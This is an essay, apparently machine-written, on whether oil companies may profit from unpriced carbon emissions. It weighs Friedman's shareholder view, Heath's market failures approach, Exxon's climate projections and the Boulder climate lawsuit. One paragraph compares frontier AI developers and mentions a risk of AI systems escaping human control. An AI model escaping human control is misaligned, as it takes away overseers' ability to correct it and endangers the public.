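# Oil companies, unpriced carbon emissions and what market failures ethics implies for AI developers

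## Unpriced carbon emissions and the main theories of business ethics

Business ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that studies what firms and the people who run them owe to everybody else. One of its hardest cases is the firm that obeys the law and still harms people who never did business with it. Oil and gas companies are probably the largest example. Most of the world depends on the fuel they sell, but burning it warms the climate, and sellers and buyers pay for at most a small part of the damage.

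The case is especially difficult for the market failures approach, which the philosopher Joseph Heath has defended since 2004. Heath holds that firms may seek profit because competitive markets are efficient, and that for the same reason they may not profit by exploiting market failures. Unpriced carbon emissions are a textbook market failure, and the whole oil industry makes its money selling fuels that produce them.

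### One barrel, from the well to the exhaust

On 4 December 2026, a barrel (42 US gallons) of Brent crude, the main world benchmark, cost $93.38, up from $63.85 a year earlier (Hostetler, 2026, *Current price of oil as of Dec. 4, 2026*). Much of the rise is due to war. The conflict with Iran has impeded most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which used to carry a fifth of the world's oil and natural gas (Chapman, 2026, *ExxonMobil and Chevron top Q3 estimates on higher prices and strong output*).

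Many people benefit from oil. It gets drivers to work, which is the point of the business, though no company's accounts record that benefit. According to *The Oil and Gas Industry in Net Zero Transitions* (2023), by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy markets, the industry had taken in close to $3.5 trillion a year on average since 2018. Around half went to governments, 40% went back into investment, and 10% went to shareholders or paid down debt. The industry also employs nearly 12 million people. Owners do better when prices spike. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, BP, Chevron, Exxon Mobil, Shell and TotalEnergies earned a combined $56 billion and spent $12.3 billion buying back their own shares, according to Bousso's *Big Oil Pockets Near-Record Profits but Spending Restraint Signals Long-Term Doubts* (2026).

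The barrel also causes carbon emissions at each stage. The same IEA report gives world averages for extraction and refining, which include methane and other gases converted to their carbon dioxide equivalent. The figure for burning comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Greenhouse Gas Equivalencies Calculator*.

| Stage | Emissions per barrel | Damage at $100 a tonne |
|---|---|---|
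| Extraction and processing | 60 kg | $6.00 |
| Refining | 35 kg | $3.50 |
| Burning | 430 kg | $43.00 |
| Total, without transport | 525 kg | $52.50 |

The last column requires an estimate of the social cost of carbon, which is the total damage, in money, from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Ritchie and Rosado (2026) point out in *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions?* that estimates range widely but the median ones tend to exceed $100, so $100 is a fairly cautious round number. At $100 a tonne, a barrel of oil does about $52 of damage, whether it sells for $93 or, as it did a year earlier, for $64.

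People far from the sale, in distance or in time, bear most of the $52. Mintz-Woo (2022), in *Fossil Fuels*, adds a closer group, those who breathe the local air pollution from extracting and burning the fuel. Their losses come on top of the $52, since the social cost of carbon covers only climate damage.

None of these people took part in the transaction, so the price does not include the damage to them. The oil company pays for rigs, wages, royalties and taxes, and the driver weighs the price at the pump against the worth of the journey, but neither pays for a failed harvest in 2060. Economists call this a negative externality, a cost of an activity that falls on third parties and that the price between buyer and seller does not reflect. Mintz-Woo explains in *Carbon pricing ethics* that when the harmful effects of an activity cost the actor nothing, there will be too much of that activity.

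"Too much" here means more than is Pareto efficient. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no change could make anybody better off without making somebody else worse off. Suppose that buyer and seller together gain $20 from the sale of one more barrel, and that strangers lose $52. The strangers could offer the pair $30 to cancel the sale, and everybody would be better off, so the sale is inefficient. It still goes through because the strangers cannot get together to make the offer. There are billions of them, in every country, and many are not yet born.

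Mintz-Woo gives the example of fuel for an ambulance on its way to an emergency operation. The gain from that fuel is far greater than $52, so the strangers would not be willing to offer enough to stop the sale. Burning it is efficient even after counting the climate damage. The efficient amount of oil is therefore less than the world burns now, but more than zero.

A market failure is any departure from the conditions of perfect competition that makes the outcome Pareto inefficient. Under perfect competition, there are many well-informed buyers and sellers, none of whom can set the price, and people bear only the costs they agreed to. Monopoly is a market failure, and so is a sale in which only the seller knows the goods are bad. Climate change is also a market failure, and the economist Nicholas Stern called it the largest externality ever seen.

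### How much of the world's carbon has a price

Governments can make emitters pay for the harm their emissions cause by setting a carbon price, which is a charge per tonne of carbon dioxide. The two main ways to do this are a carbon tax and cap and trade. A carbon tax sets the charge directly. Under cap and trade, the government limits total emissions, issues permits up to that limit and lets firms trade them, and the trading determines the price.

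The World Bank's *Carbon pricing raises over $107 billion in government revenue* (2026) gives the latest figures. Eighty-seven carbon pricing policies now cover just over 29% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The average price is nearly $21 a tonne, about double that of a decade ago. At that price, the carbon charge for burning a barrel of oil would be about $9, compared with $43 in damage.

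A few expensive schemes pull up the average price, so most schemes charge less than the average. Ritchie and Rosado sorted the world's carbon dioxide emissions by carbon price. Less than 0.5% are priced above $100 a tonne, in Norway, Sweden, Uruguay and a few other countries. Around 5%, mostly in the European Union's trading scheme, are priced at $65 to $90. Most of the remaining schemes charge less than $10, and some charge barely a dollar. The other 71% of emissions have no carbon price.

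The share of oil emissions that is priced may be lower than these totals suggest. According to the World Bank's *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing 2026* (2026), its previous edition found that more than half of the emissions from electricity generation were priced, with uneven coverage elsewhere. Power stations mostly burn coal and gas, while most oil goes into cars, lorries, ships and planes. Carbon pricing has also had setbacks in transport. Canada abolished its federal fuel charge in April 2025, which was the main reason carbon tax revenue worldwide fell by 20% that year, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*. On 4 December 2026 governments again failed to agree on a carbon price for international shipping. The United States and Saudi Arabia, two of the largest oil producers, opposed any mandatory charge, and the earliest date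 for a carbon price is now 2029, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026).

A harm or risk is "unpriced" when the party causing it pays little or nothing for it through taxes, permits, liability or insurance. Emissions from most oil are unpriced in this sense, but emissions from petrol in Norway, where the average carbon price is $214 a tonne, are not. Many countries also charge ordinary fuel duty, which makes driving more expensive and discourages some fuel use. The World Bank leaves this duty out of its count of direct carbon prices, and governments rarely set it by the carbon in the fuel.

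Ritchie and Rosado calculate that a carbon price of $100 a tonne would add only around 15% to the cost of petrol, or about 89 cents to a US gallon. By comparison, Chapman reported that regular petrol in the US rose by about 38% in the year to October 2026, an increase that was not caused by a carbon price.

### The rival theories

Shareholder theory, which the economist Milton Friedman made famous in 1970, holds that managers' only duty is to earn as much as they can for the owners within the law. On this view, an oil company that obeys the law has no further duty regarding its carbon emissions. If the emissions do too much damage, it is up to legislators to address it.

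Heath's market failures approach keeps much of the shareholder view but differs in the limits it places on profit-seeking. Rauterberg (2016), reviewing Heath's book for the *Michigan Law Review*, describes the approach as endorsing much of the shareholder view while strongly criticising how people apply it. The law blocks only some ways of profiting from market failures, and Heath thinks it is wrong to use the others too. In his view, managers therefore have beyond-compliance duties, which are moral duties that go further than the law requires, including a duty to minimise negative externalities. Endörfer and Larue, who criticise the approach in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, call it one of the most prominent theories of business ethics in recent years.

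Other philosophers start from the victims. On a harm-based view, it is wrong to seriously harm people without a good enough justification, whether or not the market is efficient. If the victims have rights to life, health or subsistence, cheap fuel for others may not count as a justification at all. Views based on justice concern who has benefited, who is worst off and who owes repair. Within business ethics, Abraham Singer has proposed adding duties of justice to Heath's list, so that managers must also help to reduce political, social and economic inequality. *Between Market Failures and Justice Failures* compares the two positions. A carbon tax illustrates how these views differ from Heath's. If the government collects the full $52 on each barrel and spends it on roads, the market may be efficient even though the people who lose their harvests receive no compensation.

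Stakeholder theory, which dates back to R. Edward Freeman's 1984 work, is the leading view in business ethics, according to Rauterberg. It holds that managers should balance the interests of all the groups that the firm's actions affect: employees, suppliers, consumers, owners and the broader society. These groups include people harmed by climate change, so an oil company that gives their losses no weight is doing wrong. The theory also requires companies to cut emissions where doing so costs the other groups little. Extraction emits 60 kg a barrel on average, but the Norwegian company Equinor emits only 8 kg in Norway. Methane accounts for half of the emissions from oil and gas operations, and the IEA judges that companies can tackle the leaks very cheaply, so a company that doesn't fix them is failing to balance the interests of those affected.

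But burning the oil accounts for more than four fifths of a barrel's emissions, and the direct way for a company to reduce those is to sell less oil. Employees want their jobs, governments want their half of the revenue, and customers want fuel they can afford when American diesel costs $6.32 a gallon. People harmed by climate change want the oil to stay in the ground. One board might expand production and pay for flood defences, another might hold output steady, and a third might close its fields over twenty years. Each could sincerely call its choice a balance, because the instruction to balance interests doesn't specify how to weigh a driller's job against a farmer's lost harvest.

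Defenders of stakeholder theory could rank competing interests by valuing them all in money, or by putting threats to life ahead of everything else. But the ranking would then come from welfare economics or from a theory of rights, and the idea of a stakeholder would add little to it. Heath has a more practical worry, that well-organised groups will get more of a hearing than others. Oil is nearly the worst case of this, because workers can strike, customers can buy elsewhere and shareholders can vote, but people born in 2050 can't do any of these things now.

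Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University and an admirer of Heath, considers both the shareholder and the stakeholder theory "either false, or vacuous", depending on the reading. This is a little too harsh on stakeholder theory in the case of oil, since the theory does condemn indifference and open methane leaks. But it gives no clear answer on how much oil to sell, which matters far more.

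### Why oil is a hard test

Oil is legal, useful, very profitable and harmful on a large scale. Oil and gas provide more than half of the world's energy. Producing, moving and processing them causes just under 15% of energy-related greenhouse gas emissions, and using them causes another 40%, according to the IEA's *Emissions from Oil and Gas Operations in Net Zero Transitions* (2023). The profits also depend partly on governments not doing more to limit emissions. The IEA valued the world's private oil and gas companies at around $6 trillion under the policies of 2023, 25% less if countries met all their climate pledges, and 60% less if the world got on track to limit warming to 1.5 °C.

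Anyone who would permit all of this has to explain why the lack of a law makes it acceptable to impose $52 of damage on strangers with every barrel, while anyone who would forbid all of it has to explain why even the ambulance's fuel should be ruled out. A total ban would also go further than climate policy does. In the IEA's scenario for 1.5 °C, the world still produces some 24 million barrels a day in 2050, three quarters of it for uses such as petrochemicals that do not burn the oil. Mintz-Woo traces much of the quarrel over climate policy to a similar disagreement. Some people regard emitting as generally wrong and want to prohibit and fine it, while others regard it as wrong at the margin, when the emitter does not face the cost. The second view seems to fit oil better, but it does not settle what a company should do while nobody makes it face the cost.

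Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, seem to be in a similar position. Their products are legal and useful, but many AI researchers believe that developing them carries some risk of catastrophe for the public, through misuse or through systems that escape human control. The developers pay little or nothing for that risk. If an oil company must hold back because it profits from a cost that others bear, perhaps an AI developer must too. The parallel may fail, though. Carbon damage is already happening, and economists can estimate it by the tonne. An AI catastrophe is a possibility, experts disagree widely about how likely it is, and it could leave nobody to compensate. The question is which verdicts on oil companies also hold for AI developers, and which of these differences change the answer.

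## Whether obeying the law is enough

Of the rival theories, shareholder theory is the kindest to oil companies, and the case for it is better than it first sounds.

### Friedman's rules of the game

In a 1970 essay for the *New York Times Magazine*, Milton Friedman argued that a business has one social responsibility, which is to increase its profits "so long as it stays within the rules of the game". He defined those rules as open and free competition "without deception or fraud". He expected managers to respect ethical custom as well as the law.

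Friedman's argument starts from the premise that managers are employees of the owners and handle the owners' money. He imagines an executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interest justifies. The executive is spending the shareholders' money if returns fall, the customers' if prices rise, and the employees' if wages fall. In effect, the executive has levied a tax and decided how to spend it without having been elected. In a democracy, those are jobs for elected officials, with courts to check them.

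If an oil company's board decided to sell only the barrels that customers would still buy if they had to pay for each barrel's $52 of climate damage, it would be imposing something like a carbon tax of $100 a tonne on them, which is more than almost any government charges. Similarly, when Canada abolished its fuel charge, an oil company could have tried to preserve the charge's effect by supplying Canadians with less fuel, but it would have been overruling an elected government.

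Defenders of this view also appeal to a division of labour. Oil companies know how to find and refine oil cheaply, but they are badly placed to judge how much warming the world should accept, or whether a poor commuter's petrol matters more than a tourist's flight. A government can make those judgments, apply one rule to every company and return the revenue from a carbon price to people who can't afford the higher cost of fuel. A company that holds back on its own can do none of this, and it usually can't tell which fuel will go to ambulances.

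The comparison with taxation is weaker than it looks. A tax takes money that belongs to somebody else, but it is disputed whether the profit on a barrel of oil whose emissions are unpriced properly belongs to the shareholders, since they earned it by leaving strangers with a loss. Nobody needs a mandate to stop harming people. For example, a factory owner who stops dumping waste in a river before any law forbids it is not usurping the legislature, even if the factory's prices go up. The argument from the division of labour is better, but it relies on governments doing their part, and most of the world's emissions still have no price.

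### Two arguments for profit

People who defend profit-seeking often argue both that the owners are entitled to the profit and that society does better when firms pursue it. In *But What if Maximizing Profits Destroys the Planet?*, the philosopher Brian Berkey argues that these two reasons support different rules for managers, and that neither rule is compatible with limiting global warming to acceptable levels.

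According to what Berkey calls the property-rights argument, shareholders own the firm, so managers have duties to them based on property or contract, and must therefore aim for the highest returns. The social-welfare argument comes from economics. Its first premise is that under perfect competition, people's preferences are satisfied as fully as possible when everyone seeks profit. Its second is that real markets are close enough to perfect ones that profit is still the best rule for managers to follow.

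Berkey uses a house to show that serving an owner's property right and serving social welfare can require different decisions. The owner plans to live there for about ten years and then sell, and hires a manager to handle repairs and renovations for the largest possible return. In the last year before the sale, the manager has to replace the pipes and the insulation. Cheap pipes will leave the next owner with expensive repairs, but inspectors can't yet tell them from good ones. The cheap insulation is legal, though experts widely believe it causes cancer, and few buyers know about the risk. Neither saving would lower the sale price. Berkey concludes that a manager who serves the owner's property right should buy the cheap materials, while one who serves social welfare should care about the long-run value of the house and buy the good ones, even at considerable cost to the owner.

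Managers face similar choices. One strategy might bring enormous profits for 10 to 20 years and then probable bankruptcy, while another brings small returns for 50 years and strong ones for centuries afterwards. The property-rights argument supports the first strategy, because only today's shareholders have rights, while the social-welfare argument supports the second. Defenders of profit could try to reconcile the arguments by saying that property rights exist because they are good for society. Berkey answers that the two arguments would still give managers conflicting instructions, because respecting today's owners can't require a manager to look after whoever owns the property next.

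But the house example depends on the buyer's ignorance. A buyer who knew about the pipes would offer less, which would give the seller a reason to install good ones. Investors can inspect a large company more easily than a buyer can inspect plumbing. If they expect the company to go bankrupt in twenty years, its shares should be cheaper today, so present shareholders already have a stake in the more distant future. Berkey says that any overlap between the two rules is coincidental, which seems too strong for companies whose prospects investors can see. But this gives companies little reason to protect the climate, because share prices reflect what future shareholders stand to lose and leave out a farmer's lost harvest in 2060 unless somebody is going to make the company pay for it.

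The insulation example is a bigger problem for Friedman than the pipes example. Berkey notes that some readers will think it wrong to install the insulation, whoever owns the house, because protecting people from deadly risks can outweigh property rights. If so, it can outweigh shareholders' rights too. Owners can't authorise a manager to do something they would be wrong to do themselves. So even if ownership settles who should get the profit from a barrel of oil, it doesn't show that selling the oil was acceptable.

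### What shareholders want

The owner of Berkey's house wanted money above all. Many shareholders also care about other things. In a 2017 paper, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued that managers should therefore maximise shareholders' welfare rather than the market value of their shares.

Friedman argued that a company should pay public-spirited shareholders their profits and let them give to whatever causes they like. Hart and Zingales accept this for ordinary charity, where a dollar does the same good whether the company or the shareholder gives it, but not when the harm is part of how the company makes its money. Their example is Walmart selling high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass shootings. Shareholders who worry about shootings could spend their dividends on gun control, but it would probably be more effective for Walmart to stop selling the magazines.

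Oil has the same structure. Suppose a company makes a $20 profit on a barrel that emits a total of 525 kg of carbon dioxide. Shareholders could undo the damage with that $20 only if they could remove the carbon dioxide from the air for about $38 a tonne. Removing it by machine costs many times more, so leaving the barrel in the ground is much cheaper.

Hart and Zingales propose that shareholders vote on such policies. A vote might favour restraint even if the shareholders are fairly selfish. Suppose someone owns a millionth of an oil company and cares about other people's losses only a hundredth as much as their own. Another million barrels would earn the company $20 million, of which this shareholder would get $20, but would also do $52 million of damage. Subtracting the other shareholders' gains leaves a net loss to other people of about $32 million, which matters as much to this shareholder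 as losing $320,000 of their own. So the shareholder should vote to leave the oil in the ground.

This partly answers Friedman's worry about mandates, since managers who hold back after such a vote are spending the owners' money with the owners' consent, though the customers who pay more for petrol still haven't consented. But the protection of strangers then depends on who owns the shares. Hart and Zingales's rule is that managers should follow the shareholders' wishes, and their theory doesn't address what those wishes ought to be. If the shareholders care about nobody else, managers who follow the rule will again maximize profit, and the farmer will be harmed just as much.

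### Why an oil company may oppose a carbon tax

Berkey argues that if oil companies maximise returns for their present shareholders, they will get as much profit as possible out of their existing reserves over the next few decades. They have the expertise, equipment and political connections to do this, but no such advantages in clean energy. Fossil fuel companies accounted for only 1% of the world's investment in clean energy in 2023. As long as oil companies keep fossil energy cheap, most other profit-maximising firms will also go on buying it.

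A rule of maximising long-run profit would not make oil companies hold back, even though warming is bad for business. Berkey cites an estimate that keeping warming to 1.5 °C rather than 2 °C would save 1.5% to 2% of gross world product by 2050, and 3.5% by 2100. But under this rule each manager maximises the profits of one firm, not of all firms together. When a company sells a barrel, it keeps the whole $20, while the $52 of damage spreads across the world. Even a company that bore a thousandth of all climate damage would lose only about five cents on that barrel. So every company sells, and nearly all of them end up with less profit than if they had all held back. This is a collective action problem, and the usual remedy is a policy that changes everybody's incentives, such as a carbon tax.

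Berkey argues that some oil companies probably can't survive a move to clean energy, because they are too far behind or can't recruit the people they would need. These companies would maximise long-run profit by selling as much fuel as possible before they close. A carbon tax would reduce those sales, so their managers have a profit reason to oppose it, and they might succeed because the companies are rich and good at lobbying. All managers could therefore do exactly what the profit rule requires, and the world could still fail to avoid severe climate change.

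Private oil and gas companies plausibly have a motive to resist climate policy, given how much of their value they would lose if the world got on track for 1.5 °C. But the motive varies between companies. Natural gas emits less carbon than coal for the same electricity, so a company with plenty of gas might gain from a moderate carbon tax, and Exxon among others has publicly endorsed one. Berkey's argument requires only some large companies to have reason to resist, but that supports the conclusion that profit-seeking could block climate policy, not that it must.

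A defender of Friedman can reply that Berkey has tested only half of a system in which companies pursue profit and governments set the rules. If governments charged $100 for every tonne of carbon dioxide, the same managers with the same motives would close wells that became unprofitable. The economic case for profit-seeking has always assumed that there are no negative externalities, so in an industry with a huge one, it supports profit-seeking only with a carbon price. On this view, legislators are to blame if that price is missing.

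This is a good reply, and it shows that the profit motive doesn't make warming unavoidable. But it works only if companies leave governments free to do their part. A defence lawyer may do everything lawful for a guilty client because a prosecutor and a judge are also at work, but that doesn't excuse a lawyer who has arranged for the prosecutor to stay away. Under a simple rule of seeking profit within the law, an oil company should block a carbon tax whenever doing so is legal and profitable. To preserve the division of labour between companies and governments, Friedman's defenders would have to forbid this. They would then have accepted a duty beyond obeying the law, and it would be harder to explain why companies should have only one. Heath's duty not to exploit market failures is one attempt to say what the other duties are.

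Legal permission surely excuses a company less if the company helped to write the law, because it is then partly responsible for the gap it relies on. The oil industry is still trying to shape the rules. Inside Climate News' *Boulder, Colorado, and Big Oil Prepare for High-Stakes Clash in Supreme Court* describes a bill in Congress, the Stop Climate Shakedowns Act, that would give fossil fuel companies immunity from climate liability. Its two sponsors have also backed Exxon in court, along with dozens of other parties. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group opposed to the companies, reports that nearly two-thirds of the organisations that filed briefs on their side had funding ties to fossil fuel interests or to donors behind climate denial, though these organisations might have held the same opinion without the money. Voters also dislike expensive petrol, so some governments would have refused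 a carbon price whatever the companies did. Legal permission therefore excuses a company less the more its lobbying changed the law, which is hard to measure, and less still if its lobbyists misled people. The same test would apply to AI developers who lobby over AI legislation.

### Selling and deceiving

Even Friedman's rules forbid deception, and the best-known evidence of it concerns Exxon. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes gathered all the known global warming projections that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003, in internal documents and journal articles. They compared these projections with the temperatures that followed.

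Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate. On average, Exxon's scientists projected warming of 0.20 ± 0.04 °C per decade, which matched independent projections by academic and government scientists. On a scale where 100% is a perfect forecast, the company's projections scored 72% on average. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%. Exxon's scientists also rejected the idea of a coming ice age and correctly expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000.

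The company's leaders sounded much less sure in public. In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models" or on "sheer speculation".

Exxon rejected the study's conclusions. A spokesman said people who claim "Exxon knew" are wrong, and the company pointed to a 2019 ruling by a New York judge that it had not misled investors. That case was about how Exxon accounted for the future costs of climate regulation. The judge wrote that the ruling did not absolve the company of responsibility for contributing to climate change.

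The study is strong evidence of what Exxon's scientists knew but weaker evidence of secrecy, since some of the projections appeared in journals anyone could read. The damaging part is the contrast between those projections and what Raymond told the public about projections in general.

But suppose an oil company had published all its research, never paid anybody to spread doubt, and printed a climate warning on every pump. Each of its barrels would still do $52 of damage. Honesty mainly protects customers, who are not the main victims here. Drivers today can easily find out that petrol warms the climate, and most of them fill up anyway. More honesty in the 1980s might have helped the victims indirectly, by leading voters and legislators to act sooner. That is a serious charge against any company that misled them, but it doesn't settle whether an honest company may sell the same fuel.

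### What the American lawsuits rest on

Dozens of American states, cities and counties have sued fossil fuel companies over climate damage, and their suits combine complaints about selling fossil fuels with complaints about deception. None has reached trial, according to Legal Planet's guide to the litigation, written by UCLA law professors. Yoder's *As climate lawsuits advance, the oil industry enters 'panic mode'* (2026) reports that the cases moving towards a jury include one for wrongful death.

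The most important current case is *Suncor v. Boulder County*. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued Exxon Mobil and Suncor in 2018 for help with the costs of heat waves, wildfires, droughts and floods. Colorado's Supreme Court voted five to two in May 2025 to let the suit go ahead, and the companies appealed. The US Supreme Court heard the case on 5 October 2026 and had not ruled by late October, according to Resilience's *U.S. Supreme Court to decide whether climate suits can go forward* (2026).

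Boulder's original claims included nuisance, trespass, unjust enrichment, conspiracy and breach of Colorado's consumer protection law. A nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with people's use of their land or with a right the public shares. Unjust enrichment means keeping a benefit at somebody else's expense when fairness requires giving it up. Accounts differ on which claims remain. Legal Planet lists the consumer protection claim, while Inside Climate News says the claims before the Supreme Court are strictly ones like nuisance and trespass.

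Boulder accuses the companies both of producing and selling fossil fuels at levels that change the climate and of hiding the dangers while they did so. Of its claims, nuisance and trespass come closest to the idea that selling alone can be wrong, because a company can in principle commit either without lying. In court, though, Boulder relied heavily on the deception. *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) quotes Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell: "This case is not about emissions. It's about deception and about producers."

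Russell had good legal reasons to say so. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act had displaced nuisance claims under federal common law, and the companies say that the act and the Constitution also rule out state claims over global emissions. Justice Brett Kavanaugh spoke of a "wall of precedents" on pollution that crosses state lines. Claims about deception are safer, because the Clean Air Act regulates emissions, not what companies tell the public. Alejandro Camacho, one of the UCLA professors, says no federal statute has ever overridden a state deception claim. Justice Elena Kagan compared Boulder's suit to those against tobacco and opioid companies, but she also suggested that its theory of injury rested on excessive emissions. She was probably right about both. A suit about emissions themselves would look more like the one Dutch environmentalists brought against Shell.

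The companies' argument resembles Friedman's, with juries in place of managers. Their lawyer, Kannon Shanmugam, warned that some 90,000 municipalities could end up making national and international energy policy (ABC News, *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers*, 2026). Boulder answers that it wants compensation for damage, not control over anyone's emissions. Camacho agrees that a damages award is not regulation, because it sets no standard that binds anyone outside the case.

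The Court could avoid all this by deciding that it has no jurisdiction yet, since Colorado's courts have not reached a final judgment. Boulder's suit would then continue, as it would after a tie, which is possible because Justice Samuel Alito has withdrawn, leaving eight justices. A broad ruling for the companies would probably end this suit and dozens like it. A narrower ruling might stop Colorado from applying its law to emitters in other states but let the deception claims proceed. That outcome would be closest to Friedman's rules, because the companies could be liable for deception but not for selling their products.

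Another state's high court rejected even the deception claims, Legal Newsline reported, on the ground that oil companies have no "duty to warn the entire human race" about climate change. In a separate opinion, Justice Matthew Fader wrote that "tort law is not up to the task". Fader was judging what courts can handle, and he could be right even if the companies acted wrongly.

If the plaintiffs win large awards, liability will put a late and uneven price on some of the damage. The companies warn of "ruinous liability", though a group of climate and environmental economists told the Court that costs on that scale are unlikely. If the companies win a broad ruling, state courts will have to leave the matter to the federal government. But Drugmand notes that the Environmental Protection Agency has recently disavowed its authority to regulate greenhouse gas emissions. Congress has never passed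 a carbon price. Local taxpayers would keep paying for the fires and floods, and an oil company could obey every rule without paying for any of the damage its fuel does when Americans burn it.

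## What the market failures approach asks of an oil company

A company that obeys every rule has done all that Friedman required, even if it pays for none of the damage it causes. Heath thinks it may still be acting wrongly, though his argument starts from a defence of profit that Friedman would mostly have accepted.

### Why firms may seek profit

Competition allows people to treat each other in ways that everyday morality would forbid. Heath, in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), gives the example of a petrol station owner about to cut prices. An owner who followed the golden rule would first ask how they would like it if the station across the street did the same, and might then leave prices alone. Drivers gain when stations compete, so the public doesn't want owners to think like this. The price cut harms the rival, but Heath thinks the benefit to everybody else outweighs the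 harm.

The first welfare theorem, which Heath calls the invisible hand theorem, is a precise version of this idea. It states that perfectly competitive markets produce Pareto efficient outcomes. Heath credits the proof to the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu.

The proof starts by supposing that a different arrangement of the economy would make one person better off and nobody worse off. At market prices, that person's new purchases must cost more than they can afford, or they would have bought them already. Everybody else's new purchases must cost at least what they spend now, or they too could have found something better. So the new goods are worth more in total than the goods people buy now, and some firm could have made a larger profit by producing them. But every firm is already making the largest profit it can, so the new arrangement is impossible.

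Heath permits firms to seek profit because of that last step. If firms didn't try to maximise profit, they might leave better uses of labour and materials untried. Managers needn't care about efficiency for this to work, and it is probably better if they don't. Von Kriegstein (2016), in *Professionalism, Agency, and Market Failures*, compares them to players in a soccer tournament organised to entertain a crowd. The tournament will probably be dull unless the players are trying to win.

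The proof also assumes that people's welfare depends only on what they buy and sell, and carbon emissions break this assumption. If other people burned less petrol, a farmer in 2060 could be better off while buying the same things. It then no longer follows that better-off people must be spending more, so the theorem no longer rules out an improvement.

Heath relies heavily on efficiency because he thinks people can agree on it even when they disagree about fairness. His 2014 book, quoted in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, contrasts "win–win transformations" with arguments for equality, where some people gain and others lose. He calls this outlook a minimally controversial contractualism, meaning it appeals only to terms of cooperation that everybody has reason to accept. Pouryousefi (2023), in a review of Heath's 2023 book *Ethics for Capitalists*, objects that he offers little support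 for the claim that people do accept such terms. Heath's fallback is to defend the same rules as the ones with the best consequences.

### Heath's rules

Perfect competition also requires a market for everything people care about, and it rules out externalities except those that work through prices. If electric cars catch on and a refinery worker loses a job, that loss comes through a change in prices. Economists call this a pecuniary externality. It doesn't make the market inefficient, so Heath's theory doesn't count it against the carmaker. Carbon emissions harm people through the air rather than through prices, so they are the kind of externality that perfect competition rules out.

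No real market meets all these conditions. Arrow concluded in 1973 that the efficiency argument for maximising profit does not hold where they are unmet. Heath agrees, and gives the state the first responsibility for repairing the damage, through laws on pollution, competition and advertising. But he calls the law a blunt instrument. Some abuses would cost too much to police, and legislators haven't yet dealt with others.

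Gaps in a market's rules can let firms profit from harmful conduct. In 1994, soon after Hungary privatised its food production, some paprika manufacturers ground up old paint, much of it containing lead, and mixed it in to improve the colour. Honest manufacturers then had to compete with them. Heath thinks pollution works the same way. A firm that pollutes without paying can charge less than the full cost of its product because it is "displacing" costs onto others, not reducing them.

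In the market failures approach, business ethics starts where regulation leaves off. Heath's 2007 article argues that firms should not exploit market failures, even legally, or break or game the rules, and that they should behave well even when rivals don't. Firms also shouldn't oppose rule changes that aim to correct a market failure, a requirement with no counterpart in sport. His 2014 book, *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, has a more specific list of rules, including "minimize negative externalities". As a review of the book points out, Heath bases these rules on what markets need in order to work, not on rights, fairness or the greatest happiness.

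The 2023 version, in Joseph Heath's *Ethics for Capitalists*, is slightly different. As Mejia and Mass (2024) describe it, firms should "refrain from, or at least minimize" the production of negative externalities, use market power with restraint, and avoid exploiting other people's ignorance or making contracts more costly. But the book also lets firms pursue their self-interest without reservation in some decisions, including how much to produce.

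For most firms, this permission is compatible with the duty about externalities. A paper mill, for example, can make as much paper as it likes and filter its waste. The oil industry fits the rules badly, because an oil company can avoid most of the emissions from its product only by selling less of it. The duty presumably takes priority, because Heath grants the permissions for markets that work as intended and requires restraint where they fail.

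### The argument about carbon

None of these rules mentions the carbon in oil. The nearest example in the 2007 article is leaded petrol, which the petroleum industry fought hard to keep legal. Mejia and Mass report no verdict on oil companies in the 2023 book, and Mintz-Woo reports none in a 2023 review of Heath's 2021 book, *Philosophical Foundations of Climate Change Policy*. The argument below is therefore an inference from Heath's premises.

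1. Firms may seek profit because, and only so far as, competition for profit makes markets efficient.
2. So a firm may not profit by exploiting a market failure, even where the law allows it.
3. Unpriced carbon emissions from oil are a market failure.
4. An oil company exploits this failure when it sells oil that nobody would buy at a price that covered the climate damage.
5. So an oil company acts wrongly when it sells such oil, even where the law allows it.

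Premise 1 won't persuade people who think owners are simply entitled to their profits, though they still need some reason why a sale should be allowed to harm strangers. A bigger worry about premise 1 is that if the licence to seek profit depends on perfect markets, nobody has it, because no market is perfect. Von Kriegstein replies that even imperfect markets tend to be more efficient than any other system tried on a large scale. The reply is sensible, but it makes the strength of the licence a matter of degree. When a product's climate damage is about as large as its production cost, as it may be for oil, the licence is surely weaker than it is for bread.

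Premise 2 needs correction because, as Heath now accepts, some ways of profiting from a market failure are harmless or useful. A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly, and the profits from it pay for research. If a few firms are overcharging, a new company can make money by undercutting them, which helps end the overcharging. The rule should forbid profiting in ways that make the market less efficient.

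The corrected rule has an odd result for oil. When a cartel of producers holds back supply, it raises prices, which is a textbook abuse of market power, but it also reduces emissions. If buyers don't otherwise pay for carbon, the cartel may bring sales closer to the efficient level. A company that breaks the cartel by pumping more would remove one market failure and worsen another. Economists call this the problem of the second best. Heath accuses Friedman of overlooking it by assuming that a market closer to perfect competition must also be closer to perfect efficiency. But Heath's own list has a similar weakness, since following one of its rules could make the outcome worse. The carbon argument still holds if it relies on the net loss from particular sales, and not just on the failure of one condition.

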